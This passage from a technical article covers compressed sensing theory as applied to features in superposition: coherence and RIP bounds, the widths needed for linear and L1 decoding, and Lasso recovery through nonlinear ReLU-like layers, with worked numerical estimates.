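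A small coherence implies the null space property. Suppose the columns have length 1 and $Aw = 0$. The contribution of column $i$ must cancel the contributions of all the others. Taking the inner product with $a_i$ gives

$$|w_i| = \Big|\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\, a_i^\top a_j\Big| \le M\,(\|w\|_1 - |w_i|),$$

so no single entry can hold more than a share $M/(1+M)$ of the L1 norm of $w$. Any $k$ entries together hold at most $k$ times that share. This is less than half, as the null space property requires, whenever

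$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1M\right).$$

Basis pursuit then recovers every $k$-sparse input exactly. In the three-column example, $M$ is 0.707 and the limit on $k$ is 1.2, so the theorem covers inputs with one active feature. It can't cover all inputs with two, because basis pursuit fails to recover $(1,1,0)$.

Now take a layer of width $d = 4{,}096$ and a dictionary of $n = 65{,}536$ features, 16 for each dimension. The columns cannot all be at right angles, and there is a limit to how close they can come. The matrix $A^\top A$ has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are non-zero. Their squares must therefore add up to at least $n^2/d$. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of $A^\top A$, of which the diagonal accounts for only $n$. The rest falls on the $n(n-1)$ entries off the diagonal, so the largest of them satisfies

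$$M \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} \approx 0.0151.$$

A dictionary of this size has a coherence $M$ of at least 0.0151, by the Welch bound, so the coherence theorem can guarantee recovery only for $k$ up to 33. A random dictionary has much higher coherence. The cosine similarity of two random columns has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.0156, but the largest value among the 2.1 billion pairs is typically about 6.2 standard deviations. That makes $M$ about 0.097, so the theorem guarantees recovery only for $k \le 5$.

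### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property, or RIP, concerns groups of columns instead of pairs. $A$ satisfies it at order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1-\delta_s)\|x\|_2^2 \le \|Ax\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|x\|_2^2$$

for every $s$-sparse $x$. The useful order is again $2k$, since the difference between two $k$-sparse inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $2k$-sparse. Applying the left-hand inequality to this difference gives

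$$\|Ax - Ax'\|_2 \ge \sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}\;\|x - x'\|_2.$$

If $\delta_{2k} = 0.2$, the two activation vectors are at least 89% as far apart as the inputs. A spark above $2k$ only ensures that the distance is not zero. With RIP, noise can make two inputs indistinguishable only if it is large compared with the difference between them.

RIP also makes L1 minimisation stable. As Vompa (2026) recalls in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$ is enough. Suppose $h = Ax + e$, where the noise $e$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, and $\hat x$ minimises the L1 norm among all vectors that reproduce $h$ to within $\varepsilon$. Then

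$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 \le C_0\,\frac{\|x - x_k\|_1}{\sqrt k} + C_1\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of $x$ and sets the rest to zero. The constants depend only on $\delta_{2k}$. At $\delta_{2k} = 0.2$ they are about 4.2 and 8.5. Without noise, a $k$-sparse input comes back exactly. The bound also covers inputs that are only roughly sparse, such as a sentence with ten strong topics and hundreds of faint ones, at a cost proportional to the total strength of the faint ones.

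The noise term can make the bound too loose to be useful, though. Suppose $h - Ax$ is a tenth as long as $h$, so that it accounts for only 1% of the squared length of $h$. The bound then allows an error up to about 0.9 times the length of $x$. The bound covers noise in the worst possible direction, and random noise usually causes much smaller errors. But a layer's nonlinear response, which counts as noise here, is not random, so the errors it causes may not be much smaller than the bound.

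Random dictionaries satisfy RIP for much larger $k$ than coherence bounds can guarantee. According to Arora and colleagues, a matrix with Gaussian or random $\pm1/\sqrt d$ entries has the property with overwhelming probability once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(n/k)$. The $k\log(n/k)$ term comes from counting supports. For any one set of $2k$ columns, the chance that a random matrix distorts lengths too much falls exponentially with $d$. There are at most $(en/2k)^{2k}$ such sets, a number whose logarithm is $2k\ln(en/2k)$. Once $d$ is larger than a suitable multiple of this logarithm, the chance that the matrix distorts lengths too much on any of the sets is small.

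If the constant were one, a width of 4,096 with 65,536 features would allow about 970 active features. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, L1 recovery failed when $d$ fell below roughly $2k\ln(n/k)$, which would lower the limit to about 400. This lower limit applies to typical inputs, not every possible input, and is about 80 times the number guaranteed by coherence for the same random dictionary.

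There is no known efficient way to check whether a given matrix satisfies RIP. With $k = 20$ there are more than $10^{144}$ sets of 40 columns to examine, and computing the constant $\delta_{2k}$ is NP-hard in general. Engineers designing a sensor can rely on RIP when they draw the dictionary at random, but a trained network's dictionary is not random. Coherence gives a computable bound, $\delta_{2k} \le (2k-1)M$. At our dimensions, this bound is below 0.414 only when $k$ is at most 14 for the best conceivable dictionary and at most 2 for a random one.

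### What to make of such low limits

The coherence theorem assumes the worst case, in which all $k$ active features interfere as strongly as the two most similar columns do, and in the same direction. Passing the coherence test therefore proves that recovery works. Few inputs come close to this worst case, so we learn almost nothing about typical inputs if the test fails.

Trained dictionaries will usually fail both the coherence and RIP conditions. Suppose two of the 65,536 columns stand for near-synonyms and have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Coherence then guarantees recovery only for $k = 1$. The RIP guarantee fails too. Giving these two features strengths of 1 and $-1$ produces an activation vector with squared length 0.2 instead of 2, so $\delta_2$ is at least 0.9, and $\delta_k$ never decreases as $k$ increases. The solver may still easily recover inputs that contain neither word.

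High coherence can also have a harmless cause. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which each column is the sum of a large common vector and a small individual vector, so all columns point in nearly the same direction. The individual vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another. Projecting the common direction out of $h$ and every column leaves a problem with low coherence and the same $x$, so it makes sense to look for a shared component before giving up on a dictionary.

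One can test recovery for a particular dictionary $A$ without a theorem by generating sparse inputs $x$, computing $h = Ax$, and counting how often the solver recovers $x$ from $h$. This gives a success rate for inputs of the kind generated, but it does not test whether a real layer is linear.

### How much more width a linear decoder needs

Reading every feature with a fixed linear probe takes more width than L1 recovery does. Garg and colleagues worked out how much more.

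Garg and colleagues restate the classical result for L1 decoding. With a width $d$ of order $k\log(n/k)$, there is a dictionary for which basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse input exactly. For linear decoding, the estimate is $\hat x = B^\top h$, where each column $b_i$ of $B$ is the probe for one feature. They require every entry of $\hat x$ to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, for every $k$-sparse $x$ with entries between $-1$ and 1. They prove that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order $k^2\log n$ suffices and a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk$ is necessary.

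The proof that $k^2\log n$ dimensions suffice uses the dictionary columns themselves as probes. The probe for feature $i$ reads

$$a_i^\top h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\, a_i^\top a_j.$$

The sum is interference from the other active features. There are at most $k$ of them, so if all inner products between different columns are below $\varepsilon/k$, the interference stays below $\varepsilon$. Random columns with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$ achieve this. The chance that a given pair's inner product exceeds $\varepsilon/k$ is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2k^2)$, and there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so a width $d$ slightly above $4k^2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

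The necessity proof must cover every choice of probes, even probes that point in quite different directions from the columns. It starts from the $n$-by-$n$ matrix $B^\top A$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the response of probe $i$ to feature $j$. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank is at most $d$. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Garg and colleagues apply it to every group of about $n/4k$ features. If $d$ is too small, each group must contain two features that interfere by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some probe responds this strongly to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign. If exactly $k$ features with same-sign responses are active at full strength, the probe's output exceeds $\varepsilon$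 in magnitude even though its own feature is absent.

For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds even if the decoder adds a bias to each probe's output and applies a ReLU, as the encoder of a basic sparse autoencoder does.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and note that a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two. These estimates are the values of $k\ln(n/k)$ and $\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\ln\frac nk$ with the constants set to one. The true constants are different, so the comparison shows how the two requirements scale, but not whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for nonlinear recovery and too few for linear recovery. The factor of two from the simulations alone would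 raise 920 to about 1,840.

The linear figure is less certain. The construction with random columns has explicit constants, but for an error below 0.5 it needs about 2.2 million dimensions, which is no use here because a million would give every concept its own axis. The lower bound applies only when $\varepsilon$ is greater than $k^{3/2}\sqrt5/\sqrt n$, which is 2.2 in this example, more than any entry of $x$. The version for on-off features is stated for all $k$ below $\sqrt n$, so it covers 100 active concepts out of a million, but its constant is also unspecified.

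### Every input, or almost every input

The factor $k^2$ comes from asking for a uniform guarantee, in which one dictionary and one set of probes work for all $k$-sparse inputs. An adversary who has seen the dictionary could choose the $k$ features that disturb a given probe most. Vompa considers a fixed support instead, chosen before the columns are drawn at random from the unit sphere. The probes are again the columns themselves, and the strengths of the active features can be anything between $-1$ and 1 as long as they do not depend on the dictionary. Without noise, every entry of $\hat x$ is then within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here a failure probability, unrelated to the RIP constant) if

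$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this grows like $k\log n$. Noise uses up part of the error allowance, and the largest noise level for which the theorem holds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

The difference between $k$ and $k^2$ comes from how the interference adds up. Each active feature contributes a term of size about $1/\sqrt d$ to a probe's reading. If the support is independent of the dictionary, these terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and keeping this below $\varepsilon$ takes a width proportional to $k$. An adversary can choose features whose terms all have the same sign. The total is then proportional to $k/\sqrt d$, which raises the required width to order $k^2$. In both cases, the logarithm comes from requiring the bound to hold for all $n$ probes.

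The two theorems are therefore consistent. With 65,536 features and 20 active, there are more than $10^{77}$ supports. A guarantee that holds for each support with 99% probability still allows a given dictionary to fail on around $10^{75}$ of them. To exclude every failure with Vompa's formula, $\delta$ would have to be smaller than one divided by the number of supports. The logarithm in the formula would then grow to about $k\ln(n/k)$, and the required width would grow to order $k^2\ln(n/k)$, similar to the width in the theorem of Garg and colleagues.

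At a width of 4,096 with 65,536 features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula permits 31 active features, while the uniform argument permits only 5 with the same random dictionary. An error of 0.5 is just small enough to distinguish a feature of strength 1 from an absent one. If the weakest active feature has strength 0.2, the error must stay below 0.1, and the formula permits only one active feature. When basis pursuit succeeds on noiseless data, however, it recovers weak features as exactly as strong ones.

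For the million concepts with 100 active, Vompa's formula gives a requirement of about 15,300 dimensions, again with an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. This bound is somewhat conservative, since about 13,000 dimensions are enough if the interference is treated as Gaussian. Vompa tested such Gaussian estimates with 40,000 trials per setting, for up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, and found them close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. The requirement grows only in proportion to $k$, but a layer of width 4,096 would still be too narrow for linear probes to read these concepts.

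Ordinary inputs to a network do not come from an adversary, so a guarantee for almost every input is more relevant than one for every input. But Vompa's theorem requires the feature directions to be independent of which features occur together, and training tends to make them dependent. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" occur together and may have similar directions. This overlap helps on ordinary text because each feature strengthens the reading of the other, but in a sentence about Christmas in July it could make December look present. Vompa calls the connection between these theorems and real language models speculative.

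### Recovering words from summed embeddings

In the film-review experiments by Arora and colleagues, the map is exactly linear and the dictionary of trained word vectors is known. It violates both the coherence condition and RIP, because similar words have similar vectors. If even one pair of words has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the coherence theorem covers only documents with one distinct word.

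Basis pursuit still recovered words from sums of trained word vectors, and it needed half as many dimensions as with random vectors. Arora and colleagues tested it on 200 documents from each of two collections, SST and IMDB. IMDB documents are on average more than ten times as long as SST documents. They summed word vectors of 50 to 1,600 dimensions and scored the recovered words by F1, which combines the share of recovered words that are correct with the share of the document's words that were recovered. Two other kinds of trained vectors, GloVe and word2vec, did as well as random vectors on SST and better on IMDB when rescaled to length 1 and tested at 300 dimensions.

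Arora and colleagues explain this using the fact that word counts cannot be negative. If the solver also enforces this and the columns are in general position, it recovers every non-negative input with support $S$ if and only if some hyperplane contains all the columns in $S$ and has the origin and all other columns on one side. In the five-column dictionary, no such hyperplane exists for the first two columns. The average of the three false columns lies on the opposite side of the line through the first two from the origin, so at least one false column is always on the opposite side too.

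Training places words that occur in the same documents close together, which should make it easier to separate them from the rest of the vocabulary in this way. Arora and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a rigorous explanation to later work. Khodak shows that a linear program can check the condition for a single support in polynomial time, although a smoother convex problem is easier to solve in practice. On 500 documents from each collection, the trained vectors met the condition more often than random vectors did. The intuition also fits the trained vectors' poorer results on random collections of words.

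The choice of solver mattered more than it would with random columns. Other L1 methods also did well, but orthogonal matching pursuit often did poorly, probably because it depends on low coherence. A version of matching pursuit that removes negative coefficients recovered documents almost as often as basis pursuit with one type of trained vector, but did badly with GloVe.

Basis pursuit recovered some words in a document even though their vectors had a small or negative inner product with the sum $h$. A linear readout that used the word vectors as probes would have ranked those words below others that were not in the document.

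## What one nonlinear layer does to the Lasso

The guarantees in the previous section require $h$ to equal $Ax$, apart from noise. A ReLU layer with random weights violates this requirement because it sets about half of its outputs to zero. The Lasso can still recover a sparse input from such a layer, up to an overall scale, by treating the layer as linear. Plan and Vershynin (2015) proved this for Gaussian weights in *The Generalized Lasso with Non-Linear Observations*.

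Let $W$ be the layer's $d$-by-$n$ weight matrix and $w_i$ its $i$-th row. The layer outputs

$$h_i = f(w_i^\top x), \qquad i = 1,\dots,d.$$

Each output depends on $x$ only through the single number $u_i = w_i^\top x$, so statisticians call this a single-index model. The solver uses $W$ and $h$ but not $f$, which may be discontinuous or random. The entries of $W$ are independent standard Gaussians, and $x$ is a unit vector fixed before $W$ is drawn, so each $u_i$ is also a standard Gaussian.

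### A linear part and a remainder

Let $g$ be a standard Gaussian variable. The best fit to $f(g)$ by a multiple of $g$ has the slope $\mu$ and leaves a remainder of mean square $\sigma^2$:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[f(g)\,g], \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big(f(g)-\mu g\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}f(g)^2 - \mu^2.$$

We can therefore write the layer as $h = \mu Wx + z$, where $z_i = f(u_i) - \mu u_i$ is the remainder. This is the linear inversion assumption with $A = \mu W$. If we give the solver $W$ instead of $\mu W$, it estimates $\mu x$ instead of $x$.

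The ReLU can be written as $\max(u,0) = \tfrac12 u + \tfrac12|u|$, where $\tfrac12 u$ is the linear part and $\tfrac12|u|$ is the remainder, so $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. For example, an index of $u = 1.2$ gives an output of $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, and an index of $u = -1.2$ gives $-0.6 + 0.6 = 0$.

This remainder is never negative, and its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. Subtracting 0.40 from every output leaves $\mu$ unchanged, since $g$ averages zero, but cuts $\sigma^2$ from 0.25 to 0.091. The right constant $b$ is therefore 0.40 in every coordinate, even though the layer outputs 0 when $x = 0$. All $d$ outputs have the same distribution, so the average entry of $h$ is a good estimate of $b$.

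| $f(u)$ | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$, centred | $\sigma^2/\mu^2$, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (linear) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| GELU | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.096 | 0.38 |
| ReLU with bias $-1$ | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 1.72 |
| sign | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| $\lvert u\rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | infinite |

The last column matters most, because dividing the estimate of $\mu x$ by $\mu$ also divides its error by $\mu$. GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU used in many transformers, is almost as good as the ReLU. The sign function reduces each output to a single bit, yet its ratio is 0.57, compared with 1 for a ReLU without centring.

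A bias of $-1$ makes a ReLU layer much harder to invert linearly. For any ReLU with Gaussian input, $\mu$ equals the share of neurons that are on, which this bias lowers from 50% to 16%. The noise also falls, but by a smaller factor. A layer whose neurons are mostly off is therefore a poor candidate for linear inversion, even if its few active outputs are large.

### Why the remainder acts like noise

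The remainder is a fixed function of $u_i$, not ordinary noise, so it depends on the same weights the solver uses. It could in principle push the solution towards particular wrong features.

With Gaussian weights it does not, because the remainder is uncorrelated with them. Take any direction $v$ in the input space. The number $w_i^\top v$ splits into $(x^\top v)\,u_i$ and a second part that is independent of $u_i$ and has mean zero. The second part contributes nothing to the correlation with $z_i$, which leaves

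$$\mathbb{E}[z_i\, w_i^\top v] = (x^\top v)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(g)-\mu g)\,g\big] = (x^\top v)(\mu - \mu) = 0.$$

It follows that the expected squared error of a candidate $x'$, per output, is

$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}\|h - Wx'\|_2^2 = \|x' - \mu x\|_2^2 + \sigma^2.$$

For any nonlinearity, the expected squared error is smallest at $x' = \mu x$. A real layer has only $d$ outputs, so its actual squared error differs from the expectation, and the rest of the proof bounds the effect of this difference.

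Plan and Vershynin minimise the squared error subject to a cap on the L1 norm, set at $\mu\|x\|_1$. Let $e = \hat x - \mu x$ be the error of the solution. Since $\hat x$ fits $h$ at least as well as $\mu x$ does,

$$\|We\|_2^2 \le 2\,e^\top W^\top z.$$

The left side cannot be too small, because the cap restricts $e$ to directions in which moving from $\mu x$ does not increase the L1 norm. For a sparse $x$, these directions form a narrow cone whose effective dimension $D$ is of order $k\log(n/k)$, far less than $n$. If $d$ exceeds a constant times $D$, then with high probability $\|We\|_2^2$ is at least a constant times $d\,\|e\|_2^2$ for every $e$ in the cone.

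To bound the right side, they split $W^\top z$ into a part perpendicular to $x$ and a part along $x$. The weights in directions perpendicular to $x$ are independent of every $u_i$, and hence of $z$. In those directions the remainder therefore has the same effect as truly independent noise of the same length, and contributes an error in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt D$. Along $x$, the contributions $z_iu_i$ average zero but fluctuate with mean square

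$$\eta^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(g)-\mu g)^2g^2\big],$$

which is 0.75 for the ReLU and 0.27 after centring. These fluctuations add a single term to the bound, however many features there are. Putting the two sides together gives, with probability at least 99%,

$$\|\hat x - \mu x\|_2 \le C\,\frac{\sigma\sqrt{D} + \eta}{\sqrt d},$$

where $C$ is an absolute constant that they do not specify. When $f$ is linear, $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are both zero and recovery is exact.

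The cap is hard to set because it depends on the unknown $x$. If the cap is too high, $\mu x$ lies inside the allowed region, the cone becomes the whole space and $D$ rises to about $n$. A second theorem by Plan and Vershynin reduces this problem by measuring the size of the allowed region only at the scale of the error one is willing to accept. The usual penalised Lasso has no cap, but it still needs a suitable $\lambda$.

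### An estimate for a ReLU layer

Suppose $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 65{,}536$ and $k = 20$. Taking $D = k\ln(n/k) = 162$, the bound for a centred ReLU allows an error in $\mu x$ of $0.068\,C$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives a bound on the error in $x$, as a fraction of its length, of $0.14\,C$, compared with $0.23\,C$ without centring. Because $C$ is unknown, these figures don't establish that the error is small, but they do show that halving the bound takes four times the width.

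The dependence on width is already a large improvement on the RIP guarantee, which allows for worst-case noise. After centring, the norm of the remainder is 0.60 times that of the linear part of $h$. With the noise constant of 8.5 from the previous section, the RIP bound is useless here because it would permit an error with about five times the norm of $x$.

The same independence also helps in choosing $\lambda$. If a feature is absent, its column of $W$ does not affect $h$, so that column is independent of the remainder. The rule for Gaussian noise, $\lambda \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, then applies with the $\sigma$ of the centred ReLU. It gives about 1.4 for columns rescaled to length 1. If the 20 active features are equally strong, each has an entry of 0.22 in $x$ and a coefficient of about 7.2 on this scale. These coefficients should stand out clearly, though the penalty will shrink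 them by about a fifth.

Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2015), in *The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements*, removed the unknown constant by letting $d$ and $n$ grow together in a fixed ratio. They compared the nonlinear layer with a linear one that has the same weights and true Gaussian noise,

$$h^{\text{lin}} = \mu Wx + \sigma\,\xi,$$

where the entries of $\xi$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. In the limit, the error $\|\hat x - \mu x\|_2$ is exactly the same for both layers at every value of the penalty, provided that $\mu$ is not zero. The result is for a version of the Lasso that does not square the reconstruction error, so its $\lambda$ is on a different scale from ours, but they expect it to carry over to the usual version.

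They also give the size of the error for sparse inputs. Let $X$ be a randomly chosen entry of $x$, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, and let $S_\theta$ be the soft threshold from ISTA with threshold $\theta$. Above a critical value of the penalty, the error is the same as if the solver had observed each $\mu X$ separately with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\kappa$ and applied a soft threshold. The noise level $\kappa$ solves

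$$\frac dn\,\kappa^2 = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big(S_{\kappa\lambda}(\mu X + \kappa g) - \mu X\big)^2.$$

The last term is the squared error of the whole solution. The noise on each entry therefore comes from both the layer's remainder and the solver's errors on the other entries. Both matter more when there are many features per dimension.

In simulations, the formula was accurate at quite small sizes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues took inputs with 768 entries, 15% of them non-zero, and passed them through a layer with a slightly noisy sign function. The errors for this layer and its linear counterpart, averaged over 20 trials, were both close to the prediction. But the layer had 0.75 or 1.2 outputs per input entry, far more than in our example, which has 16 features per dimension.

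For the version with a cap on the L1 norm, they state a simpler bound, without giving the proof:

$$\|\hat x - \mu x\|_2 \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{D}{d-D}}.$$

To use it, we need the value of $D$, not just its order of magnitude. For the L1 norm, $D$ is close to the minimum over $\tau \ge 0$ of $k(1+\tau^2) + (n-k)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|g|-\tau,0)^2\big]$. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 65{,}536$, this gives the following, with errors as fractions of the length of $x$.

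| Active features | $D$ | Error bound, ReLU | Error bound, centred ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 226 | 24% | 15% |
| 200 | 1,559 | 78% | 47% |

With 20 equally strong features, missing one completely would cause an error of at least 22%. The 15% bound therefore rules out a complete miss, but not small false entries. The bound without centring doesn't rule out a complete miss. With 200 active features, missing one causes an error of only 7%, so an error of 47% could mean that dozens are missing.

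The formula also shows why sparsity matters in superposition. David Brillinger found in 1982 that ordinary least squares, which does not use sparsity, recovers $\mu x$ from a nonlinear function of Gaussian data when the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that when both grow, its error is $\sigma/\sqrt{d/n - 1}$, which becomes infinite as $d$ falls to $n$. Least squares therefore cannot be used in superposition, where $d < n$.

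### Biases and corrupted outputs

Real layers have biases, and some of their outputs may be far from anything that the model predicts. Mazumdar and Rawat (2018), in *Representation Learning and Recovery in the ReLU Model*, treat a ReLU layer with both complications. Each neuron has a random bias, and up to $s$ of the $d$ outputs contain errors of any size. They estimate the input and the errors together by solving

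$$\min_{x',\,e}\ \tfrac1{2d}\|h - Wx' - e\|_2^2 + \lambda\|e\|_1.$$

The L1 penalty is on the errors $e$ because they are sparse. All $n$ entries of the input can be non-zero, but $n$ must be smaller than $d$. With Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, the estimation error in $\mu x$ is then at most a constant times the larger of $\sqrt{n\log n/d}$ and $\sqrt{s\log d/d}$.

For a layer of width 4,096 with 100 inputs and 40 corrupted outputs, the first term is 0.34 and the second 0.29, so a 1% rate of arbitrary corruption does not dominate the bound. The theorem does not apply if someone who knows the weights and the input chose the corrupted outputs. It also requires fewer inputs than outputs, so it does not cover superposition. Here it mainly shows that a ReLU can still be linearised when the biases vary and a few outputs are arbitrarily corrupted. The slope $\mu$ is again the share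 of neurons that are on, now averaged over the biases.

### When the slope is zero

If $f$ is even ($f(-u) = f(u)$), the contributions from positive and negative $g$ cancel in $\mathbb{E}[f(g)g]$, so $\mu = 0$ and the expected squared error is smallest at $x' = 0$. So for a layer that outputs $|w_i^\top x|$, a correctly tuned Lasso returns an estimate close to zero, and making the layer wider brings the estimate even closer to zero.

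The Lasso fails even when $h$ contains enough information to find $x$. In general, no method can distinguish $x$ from $-x$, because they give the same outputs. This ambiguity disappears if the entries of $x$ cannot be negative, as with word counts. The Lasso still fails in that case because it relies on a correlation between $h$ and the weights that does not exist.

The Lasso can also fail when $f$ is not even. The function $u^3 - 3u$ is odd, but its slope is $\mathbb{E}[g^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 3 - 3 = 0$. This failure requires $x$ to have length 1, because the two terms don't cancel at other lengths.

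One remedy for even functions, known as lifting, is to solve for the matrix $xx^\top$ instead of $x$, since $(w_i^\top x)^2$ is linear in the entries of that matrix. *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations* (Genzel and Stollenwerk, 2020) describes this approach. It would take a lot of memory and compute for a large dictionary, since with 65,536 features the matrix has 4.3 billion entries.

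### One set of weights for every input

Plan and Vershynin fix the input $x$ before drawing the weights. Their theorem implies that for any given input, at least 99% of random layers allow accurate recovery. It doesn't guarantee that a single layer allows accurate recovery for every input, which a network needs because it uses the same weights for all of them.

Averaging over inputs closes part of the gap. Suppose the inputs come from a distribution that does not depend on the weights. If recovery of each input fails in at most 1% of random layers, then at most one layer in ten can fail on more than 10% of inputs. Most random layers therefore allow recovery of most inputs, but this argument cannot rule out inputs for which recovery fails.

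A uniform guarantee excludes them. Genzel and Stollenwerk prove one for every $f$ whose slope is bounded, which includes the ReLU. For $k$-sparse inputs of length 1 that all have the same L1 norm, such as inputs with $k$ equally strong features, a width of order

$$\frac{k\log(n/k)}{t^2}$$

is enough for the error in $\mu x$ to be at most $t$ for all of them at once, with high probability over the draw of the weights. Apart from the constants, this is no more than Plan and Vershynin need for a single input. The guarantee also allows arbitrary extra noise in $h$, as long as its root mean square is at most $t/20$.

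By comparison, a uniform guarantee for linear probes needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$, even when the layer is linear. A nonlinear layer read by a sparse solver can therefore need less width than a linear layer read by linear probes, but the size at which this advantage begins is unknown because the constants are unspecified.

Uniform recovery requires a wider layer when $f$ has a jump. A tiny change in $x$ can flip the sign of some $u_i$ and change the output from $-1$ to $1$, so success at one input is weaker evidence of success at nearby inputs. The proof replaces the jump with a steep line whose slope grows like $1/t$. The required width then grows like $1/t^4$, so halving the error $t$ takes 16 times the width instead of four. Genzel and Stollenwerk note that this rate is not the best possible for the sign function, and they improve it with an argument specific to that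 case.

### What happens to the scale of x

The sign function gives the same output for $x$ and $2x$, so we can recover only the direction of $x$. A ReLU layer without biases keeps the scale because doubling $x$ doubles $h$. The estimate is close to $x/2$ whatever the length of $x$.

With biases, the factor by which the Lasso's estimate scales the input depends on the input's length. If every neuron has a bias of $-1$, the estimate is close to $0.16x$ for an input of length 1. For an input of length 2, more neurons are on and the estimate is close to $0.31x$, so doubling the input makes the estimate nearly four times as long. Plan and Vershynin handle lengths other than 1 by treating the length as part of $f$, which changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$. We therefore cannot convert the estimate of $\mu x$ into $x$ without knowing the length.

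The relative strengths of the features within one input are still correct, apart from the error already described. Comparisons between inputs are less reliable. If "tax" has a coefficient of 0.3 in one sentence and 0.6 in another, the second sentence may not be twice as much about tax.

### Weights that are not independent Gaussian variables

In a trained dictionary, related features often have similar columns. A second result by Plan and Vershynin allows some of this similarity by letting the entries within each Gaussian row of $W$ be correlated. The solver need not know their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The correlation raises the effective dimension by at most a factor of the condition number of $\Sigma$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue.

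Suppose that the only correlated features are the earlier pair of near-synonyms, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are then 1.9, 0.1 and 1, so the condition number is 19. The theorem requires at most 19 times the width, while the coherence guarantee covered only $k = 1$. However, the bound is on the error multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which shrinks any error that moves strength from one synonym to the other to about a third of its actual size.

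Weights that are not Gaussian can cause an error that does not shrink with width. Genzel and Kutyniok (2018), in *The Mismatch Principle*, explain how to find its size. Suppose the rows of $W$ are independent draws from one distribution, with uncorrelated entries of mean 0 and variance 1. As the layer becomes wider, a Lasso whose constraint leaves enough room converges to

$$x^* = \mathbb{E}[h_i\,w_i].$$

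We can then pick any vector $v$ that we would accept as an answer, such as a multiple of $x$, and measure its distance from $x^*$, $\rho(v) = \|x^* - v\|_2$. The Lasso's error relative to $v$ is at most a constant times the sum of a term that shrinks as the layer widens and $\rho(v)$, which does not. The mismatch principle is to choose the acceptable $v$ with the smallest $\rho(v)$. For Gaussian weights, or any distribution of rows with no preferred direction, $v = \mu x$ gives $\rho(v) = 0$.

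Weights of $\pm1$ with equal probability have preferred directions. In an example from Genzel and Kutyniok, a layer with such weights outputs $\mathrm{sign}(w_i^\top x)$. The inputs $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ and $(1, \tfrac12, 0, \dots)$ give identical outputs, because adding $\pm\tfrac12$ to $\pm1$ never changes its sign. For both inputs, $x^*$ is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The multiple of the second input closest to $x^*$ is $(0.8, 0.4, 0, \dots)$, which is 0.45 away, so the second input cannot be recovered at any width. Very sparse inputs are the most vulnerable, because when many entries of similar size contribute to $w_i^\top x$, their sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the weights.

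The ReLU is safer than the sign function here. Its remainder is $\tfrac12|u|$, which does not change if every weight in a row changes sign. So if $w_i$ and $-w_i$ are equally likely, the remainder is uncorrelated with the weights, and $x^* = x/2$ exactly. This does not require a Gaussian assumption, and the same argument works for GELU. In the example with $\pm1$ weights, a ReLU layer gives $x^* = (0.5, 0.25, 0, \dots)$ for the second input, which keeps the two features in the right proportion.

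A bias removes this protection. If every neuron has a bias of $-1$, the input $(1, \tfrac12, 0, \dots)$ turns a neuron on only when its first two weights are both 1. Then $x^* = (0.125, 0.125, 0, \dots)$, so the two features appear equally strong although the first is twice as strong as the second.

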